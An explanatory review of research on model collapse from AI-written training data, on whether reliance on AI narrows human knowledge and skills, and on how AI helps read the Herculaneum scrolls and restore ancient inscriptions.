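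Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when a model starts to lose rare content, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data. In one example, they prompted models with a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued with muddled remarks about architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

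Overall, later models produced more of the text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some text that the first model never would have. New mistakes were replacing rare but genuine content, so counting a model's unusual statements would be a poor test of whether it still has rare knowledge.

The experiment was a severe test. The models were very small by current standards, and the researchers generated text with a method that searches for the most probable continuation, which makes the output less varied. In the harsher version, they also discarded all the original data, which developers don't have to do.

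### Keeping the original text

The comparison with medieval copying fails here because a scribe's original eventually wore out or rotted, while a developer can keep the original file and train every later model on it. A later model can therefore learn a fact that an earlier one missed.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much it helps to keep the original text in the training data. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model on it. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got worse at predicting the original stories. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. Models trained on an equally large collection of only AI-written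 stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of text wasn't the main reason for the difference.

They also proved a similar result for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a linear relationship to noisy data. The table shows how the error grows if the first model's error is 1.

| What each model learns from | Error after 10 rounds | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest AI-written data | 10 | Grows without limit |
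| Only AI-written data, but more in each round | 2.9 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| The original data and all the AI-written data so far | 1.55 | Stays below 1.65 |

In the last row, the data from round *i* make up 1/*i* of the total, so their noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. These contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never add up to more than π²/6, about 1.64.

These results are good evidence that models won't become useless as long as developers keep the original data, but weaker evidence that they will retain rare knowledge. The children's stories use a deliberately small range of language, and an earlier AI model wrote them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. Even when they kept the original photographs, the models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories, though the faces still varied in major ways, such as between men and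 women.

Developers may also be unable to train on all the data they have kept. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let original and AI-written data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it. The models gradually got worse.

A rare fact is more likely to be left out than the average score suggests. Suppose a collection starts with 10,000 original documents and ten rounds of AI writing add 10,000 each, for a total of 110,000. If only one original document mentions the fact, a random sample of 10,000 has a 91% chance of missing that document. But the document is still in the collection, so the developers can include it in the next sample if they know it is worth including.

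### What counts as collapse?

Researchers often disagree about model collapse because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some definitions, any increase in error counts as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit or rare data to disappear.

In a 2023 experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser's team thought the same graph showed that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped increasing.

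The same confusion affects a much-quoted warning about small amounts of AI text. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved for a simple kind of model that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. Collapse here means that, beyond some point, adding more data in the same proportions no longer reduces the error. But in the simplest version of their result, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all the data were synthetic, and at 25% it is one sixteenth. They are right that mixing in real data doesn't completely solve the problem, but a small amount of AI text may do very little harm.

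Schaeffer's team, some of whom also worked on the experiments that kept the original data, think the popular fear that future models will become useless is unrealistic. They point out that the leading AI companies already have large collections of text from before AI writing was common. They still expect models to lose some rare data, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

Theorists haven't settled how much human text is enough to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share shrinks toward zero. It also describes artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of human data isn't enough. No single percentage is likely to be safe for every model, because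 the amount needed also depends on the quality of the AI text and what the developers want to preserve.

### Would several different models help?

In most of these experiments, each model learns from its own predecessor, but on the web, text from many models mixes together. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tests whether having several different models reduces knowledge loss.

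Researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, so that each copy learned from a different part. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among them for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

A single model had the best average score over the first two or three rounds because it had all the text. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. Sixteen models started badly because each had only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved as they learned from one another. When Hodel and West used a larger model, with 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the single model deteriorated more, and 16 models did best over ten rounds.

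The benefit came from differences between the models. Adding more copies that had learned much the same things didn't prevent collapse, and two models of different designs did better than two of the same design. Replacing 10% of the AI text with original text in each round helped, especially for the single model, but the best number of models barely changed.

Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from its own output but may find something new in another model's. Arabic translation protected Greek science in a similar way.

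Another possible explanation is that dividing the text gives each model less of the bad data to learn from in later rounds. Hodel and West think this contributes to the result, but when they varied the amount of data separately, it couldn't explain the whole result. Their scores are also averages, so they don't show whether the groups kept more rare facts.

The experiment therefore supports using different models when AI text goes through several rounds of reuse, but it doesn't show that today's commercial models differ enough to help. Their developers train them on much of the same web text, so they are more like the extra copies than like models trained on separate collections.

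### Rare wordings and rare languages

The best evidence that rare language disappears first comes from *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). The researchers used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, far larger than those in the early experiments. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. Because each round started from a fresh copy, any growing damage had to come from the text.

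They tracked 50 kinds of English sentence structure in one of the models. By the tenth round, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Structures that people use for emphasis or effect, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who called," disappeared early, while plain statements lasted much longer.

Irregular verbs followed the same pattern. By the tenth round, the models used 42.7% fewer irregular forms. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third round, but "went" mostly survived because it is so common. German and Turkish word forms also became more regular.

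People lose word forms too. English speakers once said "holp" and now say "helped". Guo and colleagues found that the relation between how common a form is and how well it survives was very similar in models and people. In experiments with people, artificial languages become simpler as one learner passes them to the next, and they can lose so many distinctions that they are no longer useful. They keep enough distinctions to be useful when the learners also have to communicate with each other.

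The researchers imitated that pressure by having a larger model score each passage on whether a reader could recover its content, and keeping the best 70%. With this filter, irregular forms fell by only 15.3%. The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. On that measure, keeping a random 70% was no better than keeping everything, so the filter had to select for something useful.

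The experiment's conditions were harsh, because each round used only text from the round before. English, German and Turkish also have tens of millions of speakers or more, so the results are better evidence about rare wordings than about rare languages.

In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) argues that rare grammatical forms can carry meaning that common ones don't. In earlier experiments, she and her colleagues found that translation software turned the English word "president" into the masculine French *président* much more often than the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training on the software's own translations, the feminine plural *présidentes*, which French speakers need to describe a group of women presidents, disappeared.

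The argument is plausible for small languages but has less direct support. People may have written very little in such a language, so a modest amount of machine translation could outweigh their work. With less text, more of the language's words and expressions also appear only once or twice.

The web figures don't yet confirm this. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The 17.0% combines every other language, so the share could be much higher in small languages. The method also treats pages from before 2022 as almost entirely human-written, and would probably miss much of the older machine translation.

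### How developers use AI-written text

Developers also deliberately generate a lot of training text. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, NVIDIA used language models to rephrase about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, and the Chinese developer Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of worked reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models. Hugging Face trained its own SmolLM3 model almost entirely on other models' output in the last stage of training.

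Some developers have a model rewrite existing documents instead of inventing new ones, so the facts still come from outside the model. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that language models did worse the more synthetic text they were trained on. The researchers propose editing human text as a safer method. Rewriting should protect facts better than it protects wording, since a model that replaces an unusual phrase with a common one may leave the facts intact.

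Filtering also helps. In mathematics and programming, developers can check a model's answers automatically and train only on the correct ones. *Escaping Collapse*, a theoretical study, finds that very little curation may be enough to keep a model improving. But obscure historical claims are much harder to check automatically, unless the software has a reliable source to compare them with. A filter that favours typical, well-written prose could also discard unusual documents that contain rare knowledge, much as a school list left out the less popular Greek plays.

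Removing AI text from a web collection is difficult because most pages are unlabelled. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting such text, notes that earlier studies of collapse gave developers no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. Developers could rely more on parts of the web with less AI text. Visokay's team found AI text on only about 6% of American government and university pages, compared with 11.6% of pages from the sites with the most important links, such as Wikimedia, and 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites.

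Good results on general tests are strong evidence against a severe collapse in a released model, but they can't rule out that it lost rare knowledge. A model could improve at mathematics and programming while forgetting thousands of local facts that no test includes. Models also miss rare facts for other reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones often fail on rarely mentioned knowledge. To show that AI text was responsible, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models with and without it and test both on the same rare facts. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models because they don't have the training data.

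Old collections of human text can protect only what people had already written down, so they contain nothing about a village election in 2026 or a manuscript found last month. Developers need recent pages to cover these, but AI text is most common on the small local sites that are most likely to report on a village election.

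## Do people who rely on AI see less, learn less and record less?

People who rely on AI probably do see, learn and record less, though the evidence is uneven. AI answers cover a narrower range of claims than web pages do, but the gap has been shrinking. Students who practise with a chatbot can learn less, while results are mixed on whether doctors who use AI lose skill. The decline in public record-keeping is clearest among programmers, who ask and answer far fewer questions on open websites than they did before ChatGPT. In a 2026 economic model, such changes could destroy a society's shared knowledge, but only if people cut back their own efforts very sharply, and nobody has measured whether they do.

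These losses are separate from model collapse. Even if AI models kept all their rare knowledge, people could stop looking things up, practising skills and writing down what they find.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse is a progressive narrowing of the information people have available or use. The idea comes from Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), which counts information as lost in practice if everybody thinks it is too much effort to look up, even if a book containing it is safe in an archive.

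Peterson represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round of a simulation, 25 people choose whether to do their own research, use AI, or do nothing. Research can turn up a point anywhere on the curve. Using AI takes less effort but only yields points near the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. The latest 100 points make up the public's picture of the subject.

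People earn more when they bring that picture closer to the truth, so they have a reason to look for neglected ideas. But they have to use the results of earlier rounds to guess what research will be worth. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes the existing picture covers everything there is to know.

Peterson measures the distance between the public's picture and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI costs as much as research, 0.22 if AI is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if it is half the price. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is about 4.4 times.)

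The result depends heavily on how narrow AI is. If AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the average, cheap AI does very little harm. Without new generations, the public's picture loses its tails but doesn't keep getting worse. People can also prevent much of the damage if they quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, so the simulation doesn't show how narrow real AI answers are.

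### How varied are AI answers?

To measure this, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026, *What and Whose Knowledge?*) asked 27 language models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated an effective number of claims, much as Kestemont's team did for medieval works.

Wright's team ran the same analysis on the top 40 Google results for each topic. The web pages had an effective 3,110 claims per topic on average, while GPT-5, the most varied model, had 2,621. Web search was at least 18.7% more varied than any of the models. The true gap is probably larger, because the 40 pages sampled the web less completely than the 200 answers sampled each model. But most families of models became more varied with each release, which goes against the simplest version of Peterson's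 fear.

Hardly anybody reads 40 web pages or sends a chatbot 200 requests about one topic, so the comparison is about what a large group of people would see collectively. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, which makes it hard to interpret the finding that small models gave more varied answers than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so keep repeating the same material, but small models also make more mistakes, which the measure counts as variety.

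The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was true for none. The questions were in English, so asking in Portuguese or Japanese might produce a different mix.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked at which ideas disappear. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to be helpful and safe. The researchers compared eight families of models before and after this further training. They asked each model for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each one 50 times.

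After the further training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large finished models than in smaller unfinished ones. Peter and colleagues describe this as 45 times more likely, but the increase in probability is smaller. If an unfinished model mentioned renewable energy in 30% of its answers, the same increase in odds would bring that to 95%, about three times as often.

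Commercial models from four companies mostly followed the same pattern, although they often mentioned nuclear power. In answers about poverty and homelessness, the further training made models mention universal basic income more often and reforms aimed at landlords less often.

Many of these requests were for the best solution in a single sentence, so the models had to leave nearly everything out. Someone who asked for twenty options would probably see many of the missing ideas. The study is good evidence that developers are pushing different models toward the same first answer, but it doesn't show that the models can no longer give other answers.

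### Why AI gets rare facts wrong

A narrow answer may still be correct, but language models are also less accurate about subjects people rarely write about. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the reasons. Each time a fact appears in the training text, training adjusts the model slightly toward reproducing it. A fact that appears once produces one small adjustment, which later text can undo.

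Training also rewards plausible guesses. If a sentence is about an obscure person born in eighteenth-century France, a model that guesses "peasant" will usually do well, even though it has learned nothing about the person. Rare names have a further disadvantage because the software that prepares the text breaks them into fragments while keeping common words whole. Even a model that has learned a rare fact may not produce it, because common settings exclude unlikely words.

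Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even when given the patients' symptoms. Models that do well on standard law exams also invent local statutes and minor court cases. In a small experiment, Peterson asked two models to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian.

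Larger models recall more rare facts, according to research in the same review. This is compatible with Wright's finding that larger models give less varied answers. A large model may produce an obscure fact only when somebody asks about it directly, and a person who has never heard of the fact won't know to ask.

Many AI services now search for documents and write their answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This can supply facts the model never learned. In Wright's study, retrieval raised the effective number of claims for a typical model from about 940 to about 1,600. The improvement was smaller for countries whose topics had less varied search results. The researchers searched from the United States, so local sources may have been harder to find.

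Retrieval can't supply what nobody has put online, or what a publisher has blocked or deleted. It also works less well as AI text spreads. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which a model's answers collapsed because it was retrieving its own earlier writing. Human writers can cause the same problem. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article about its list, later models may retrieve the article as independent support for the list. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't help, because a person wrote the article.

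Some gaps in AI models are deliberate. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot had a good reason and announced the removal, but if a developer removes material without saying so, users can't easily tell the resulting gap from a gap in what people know. The remaining score of 81% also suggests that removing text about a subject takes away only part of a model's ability in it.

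### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The most discussed clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was switched on.

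The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This study compared two periods and was not a randomised test of AI's effect on doctors. The later patients were a little younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The season, the workload or some other difference between the patients could also have affected the result. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, about as often as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that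 doctors had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

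| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was still higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven, all with below-average starting rates, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate and makes its result less certain. For the experienced doctors, the trial makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the trial counted a different kind of finding.

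The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect the software to catch things may look less carefully, and they could recover quickly once they stop using it. That would be a problem of attention, which is easier to fix than a lost skill.

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than classmates without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and scored about the same on the exam as those who had practised without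 AI.

The design of the tool therefore makes a large difference. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better later, but the study included only six doctors. The software marks a spot and leaves the doctor to judge it, which is closer to a hint than an answer.

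A widely quoted MIT experiment found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions while writing, and that most couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) rightly treats this as weak evidence. The study was small and short, and neuroscientists disagree about whether weaker connections mean people are thinking less well.

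In Henrich's model of skill loss, a population needs enough good practitioners for learners to copy. AI could reduce the number of good practitioners without anyone dying or moving away. Rogers' paradox is a related problem. Copying takes each person less effort than working out an answer, but if too many people copy, too few check whether the old answers still work. The population may then be no better off than if nobody copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites simulations in which the paradox also occurs when people copy from an AI system that learns from them. The simulated people escaped it by working out a problem for themselves whenever a copied answer failed.

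### Fewer public questions and answers

Programmers have often explained their solutions to difficult problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site where other programmers can find them for years. According to a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Kallel and El Louadi discuss, activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The decline has continued.

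Stack Overflow was already losing users before ChatGPT, some of whom disliked its strict moderators. Del Rio-Chanona's team tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from this decline by measuring the fall of a quarter relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less useful.

The evidence suggests that people asked fewer hard questions too, not just fewer of the easy ones that the site had answered many times before and could lose with little harm. Users rated the remaining posts about as highly as earlier ones, and experienced users cut back on posting about as much as beginners.

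Kallel and El Louadi suggest that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal sites. If so, programmers may know as much as ever, but the reasoning would still be missing from the public record, because later readers can't search a stranger's chat history. AI companies can learn from some of these conversations, but a few firms then hold the knowledge, and its survival depends on them.

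The pattern seems similar on Wikipedia. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) cite a study, co-written by two of them, which found that people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year. It attributed the fall partly to search engines that answer questions directly, often with AI, and partly to young people's preference for social video.

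Wikipedia recruits its volunteer editors from people who visit the site, so a fall in visitors can lead to a fall in editors. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of an article doesn't see the edit button.

### An economic model of collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues ask what would happen if AI kept replacing the effort that renews shared knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. For example, knowing a patient's symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand diseases.

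People study mainly to solve their own problems, but their studying also adds a little to general knowledge. They ignore this benefit when deciding how hard to study, because nearly all of it goes to others. AI gives them good advice about their own problems, so they study less and add less to general knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when a new disease appears. If *X* is the accuracy of general knowledge, *C* is what people add in each period, and *s* is how much the world changes, then:

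new *X* = 1 / (1/(*X* + *C*) + *s*)

In an invented example where *X* is 5, *C* is 5 and *s* is 0.1, the new *X* is 1 / (0.1 + 0.1), which is 5 again, so knowledge holds steady. If people then add only half as much in each period, *X* settles at about 3.9, so society loses only about a fifth of its general knowledge.

A collapse happens only if losing knowledge leads to further loss. With less general knowledge, studying is less rewarding, so people study even less. How much less depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%.

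When the stock of knowledge, *X*, is already small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter and multiplies the effort people actually make by (1/2)^(ε/2). Knowledge therefore recovers if ε is below 4 and keeps shrinking if ε is above 4. If ε is 2, for example, people make half as much effort as before, which is more than enough to maintain the knowledge that remains. If ε is 6, they make only an eighth as much, which is too little.

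Above that line, a society can keep its general knowledge only if it starts with enough of it. Otherwise, it eventually loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount a society needs to start with, and beyond a certain accuracy every society loses its general knowledge, however much it had. Below the line, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it. On either side, improving AI can make people better off at first, but very accurate AI eventually makes them worse off.

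The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the recommended policy for a society at risk as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while people rebuild public knowledge, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. In the model, better ways of pooling what people know always help. However, a single worldwide AI may not be the best way to pool that knowledge. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

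### Objections to the economic model

Kallel and El Louadi wrote their critique partly because people on social media were claiming that the model proved AI would destroy human knowledge. They point out that the outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues didn't measure. It probably varies widely. Doctors and lawyers have to keep studying to keep their licences and avoid being sued, but hobbyists don't have to explain their solutions to strangers. An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong reaction, so a general collapse seems unlikely, though some fields could still be at risk.

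They also doubt that anyone could enforce a cap on accuracy. No company wants to make its product worse, and governments would first have to agree on how to measure accuracy. They prefer better sharing of human knowledge, which is more practical, and the model supports it just as strongly.

Kallel and El Louadi's historical argument is less convincing. They think so many past false alarms should make us doubt the latest one. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics had similar fears about printing and the internet. But a society that lost its knowledge would have left fewer people to record that the alarm was justified, so survivorship bias affects this history too. Printing also spread knowledge enormously but made some manuscripts expendable, so a new technology can increase knowledge overall and still destroy some of it.

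Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model disappears before the next arrives, leaving no older people to teach younger ones. Adding older people could make knowledge more stable, but only if they still had a chance to teach. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which companies automate beginners' tasks, so beginners miss the tacit knowledge they would have picked up from experts.

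### Can AI create general knowledge?

In the basic version of the model, only people can add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption, and in mathematics it is now false. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

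These results added to what people already knew rather than just rearranging it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. Any mathematician can now build on that construction, which makes it general knowledge in the model's sense.

Acemoglu and colleagues considered this possibility in an extension of their model, where AI adds a steady supply of new knowledge. They name formal proof checking as a field where it can. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. In the invented example, if people stopped contributing and AI added 1 in each period, a fifth of what people used to add, *X* would settle at about 2.7, more than half its original level. Even modest discoveries by AI would therefore prevent a total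 collapse, provided they covered the kind of knowledge that people had stopped producing.

They may not cover it. By itself, a computer can check a proof but can't establish why a patient recovered. Kallel and El Louadi's own example of AI creating knowledge is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades working out and publishing. Knowledge of this kind still depends on people making observations and sharing them.

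Kallel and El Louadi also propose a test. They expect AI's advice to get worse, since AI learns from what people share, whereas in the formal model the advice stays accurate and becomes useless only because people no longer know enough to apply it. So far the opposite has happened in programming, where AI has become far better while Stack Overflow has shrunk. But programming is a favourable case, because developers can check AI-written code automatically. None of the studies that Kallel and El Louadi review follows a subject without such checks, like local history, for long enough to see whether AI's answers get worse as people stop writing about it.

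## What can AI recover from damaged records, and can a model serve as a store of knowledge?

AI can recover writing that nobody has read for centuries if some physical trace of it remains. Where the letters have gone completely, AI can only suggest what they were, and many of its wrong suggestions look right. A language model that people can download and run offline holds a lot of knowledge in a small file. It would make a good guide to a stored library but a poor replacement for one, because it mixes facts with inventions and gives no reliable sources for either.

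### Reading the Herculaneum scrolls

The scrolls that Vesuvius charred are hard to read even with X-rays. Scribes wrote most of them in carbon-based ink, and the eruption turned the papyrus to carbon too. Ink and papyrus therefore absorb X-rays almost equally, as Henderson (2025) explains in *Virtually Unrolling the Herculaneum Papyri by Diffeomorphic Spiral Fitting*.

The Vesuvius Challenge team gets around this in three main steps, which Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026) describe in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*:

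1. Scan the scroll. The team fits it into a protective case and X-rays it at a particle accelerator in Grenoble. The result is a three-dimensional image made of cubes 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre across.
2. Trace the layers. Software marks where the papyrus surface probably lies, follows it around the roll and flattens it. People correct the path where it has jumped to a neighbouring layer, because a jump breaks up the lines of writing.
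3. Detect the ink. An AI model marks where it finds signs of ink. It first learned from opened fragments, where infrared photographs show the ink clearly. It then learned from places in the closed scrolls where people had cautiously marked ink, partly with the help of earlier models.

The ink model processes microscopic areas and has learned nothing about letters or words, so it can't fill in a half-visible word with a likely one. Papyrologists read the text. People's expectations could still influence which marks they label as ink, so the team needed an independent check. A sharper scan of one scroll, PHerc. Paris 4, made its ink directly visible, and the ink matched the text that contestants had recovered in 2023 from an older scan.

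The table shows how far the main readings had got by November 2026.

| Scroll | What people have read |
|---|---|
| PHerc. 1667 | All the surviving text: the lower parts of 22 columns on ethics |
| PHerc. Paris 4 | Several columns, first read in 2023 |
| PHerc. 139 | The title (Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8) and some phrases |
| PHerc. 172 | The title (Philodemus, *On Vices*, Book 1), with about 70% of the scroll unwrapped |
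| PHerc. 306B | One phrase |

PHerc. 1667 is only the core of a larger roll. Several attempts to unroll it between the 1800s and the 1980s ruined the outer layers. The remaining piece is about 8 centimetres tall, while the whole roll was 19 to 24, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026). About 4% of the surviving surface has traces of ink that nobody can decipher. The work is probably Stoic, and its last column names Aristocreon, a nephew and pupil of the philosopher Chrysippus. Ancient writers credited Chrysippus with more than 700 books, and none survives complete.

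Scholars learned from the title in PHerc. 139 alone that *On Gods* had at least eight books. Until then, they had securely identified only the first.

The phrase in PHerc. 306B took longer to read. Several teams found the same spot, but for almost a month papyrologists couldn't agree whether an M or an N followed the first eight letters. In *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, Henderson and Nicolardi (2026) report that a slightly clearer image showed two letters, alpha and iota. Ancient scribes also confused these letters when they copied books. The phrase probably means "that which is in itself desirable", although four of the seven letters in its last word are still uncertain.

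The collection has 659 catalogue numbers for unopened material. Angelotti's team thinks at least 388 of these may contain long stretches of text. Of those, 179 could be complete or nearly complete scrolls, with 21,000 to 36,000 columns of text in total. Medieval scribes passed on none of the Herculaneum works that scholars have identified so far, so most of this text would probably be new. The method won't work on every scroll, because some have layers too crushed to separate or ink too faint to detect.

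### Restoring broken inscriptions

When a piece of an inscription has broken off, no ink or carving remains to detect, so AI has to predict the missing letters from the rest of the text. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, a system that does this for ancient Greek inscriptions. The researchers tested it by hiding one to ten characters of undamaged text, so they knew the right answer. Two specialists also tried to restore hidden text, first by searching for similar inscriptions and then with Ithaca's 20 best suggestions.

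Aeneas, a later system for Latin, also finds similar inscriptions for historians to compare. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a test with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions, and ZME Science reports some of the error rates.

| | Historians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca: gaps restored exactly | 25% | 62% | 72% |
| Ithaca: character error rate | 60% | 26% | 18% |
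| Aeneas: character error rate | 39% | higher than 21% | 21% |

In both studies, historians and AI did better together than either did alone. Historians also worked faster with Aeneas, according to Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*. But the studies tested short gaps in texts that otherwise survived. Aeneas's top 20 suggestions included the right answer for 73% of gaps of up to ten characters, but for only 58% when it wasn't given the gap's length, which is often uncertain on a real stone.

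Newer systems are more accurate. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, gave three systems the same 3,000 gaps in Greek inscriptions. Their own system restored 74.5% exactly, compared with 63.0% for Ithaca and 64.0% for a Greek version of Aeneas. All three did worse on six inscriptions that scholars edited only after the systems were trained, restoring 64.4%, 48.4% and 53.0% respectively. Six inscriptions are too few to show whether the systems are less accurate on new material in general or these texts were unusually hard.

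### Handwriting, cuneiform and small languages

Much of the writing that nobody reads is in good condition, but it sits in archives in old handwriting that few people have time to transcribe. In 2024 the historian Mark Humphries and his colleagues tested general language models on English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models had character error rates of 5.7% to 7%. When a model corrected a first transcription, the rate fell to as little as 1.8%. Current models probably do better, but even 1.8% means about 36 wrong characters on a 2,000-character page. A language model's mistakes are often real words, which readers are less likely to notice than garbled ones.

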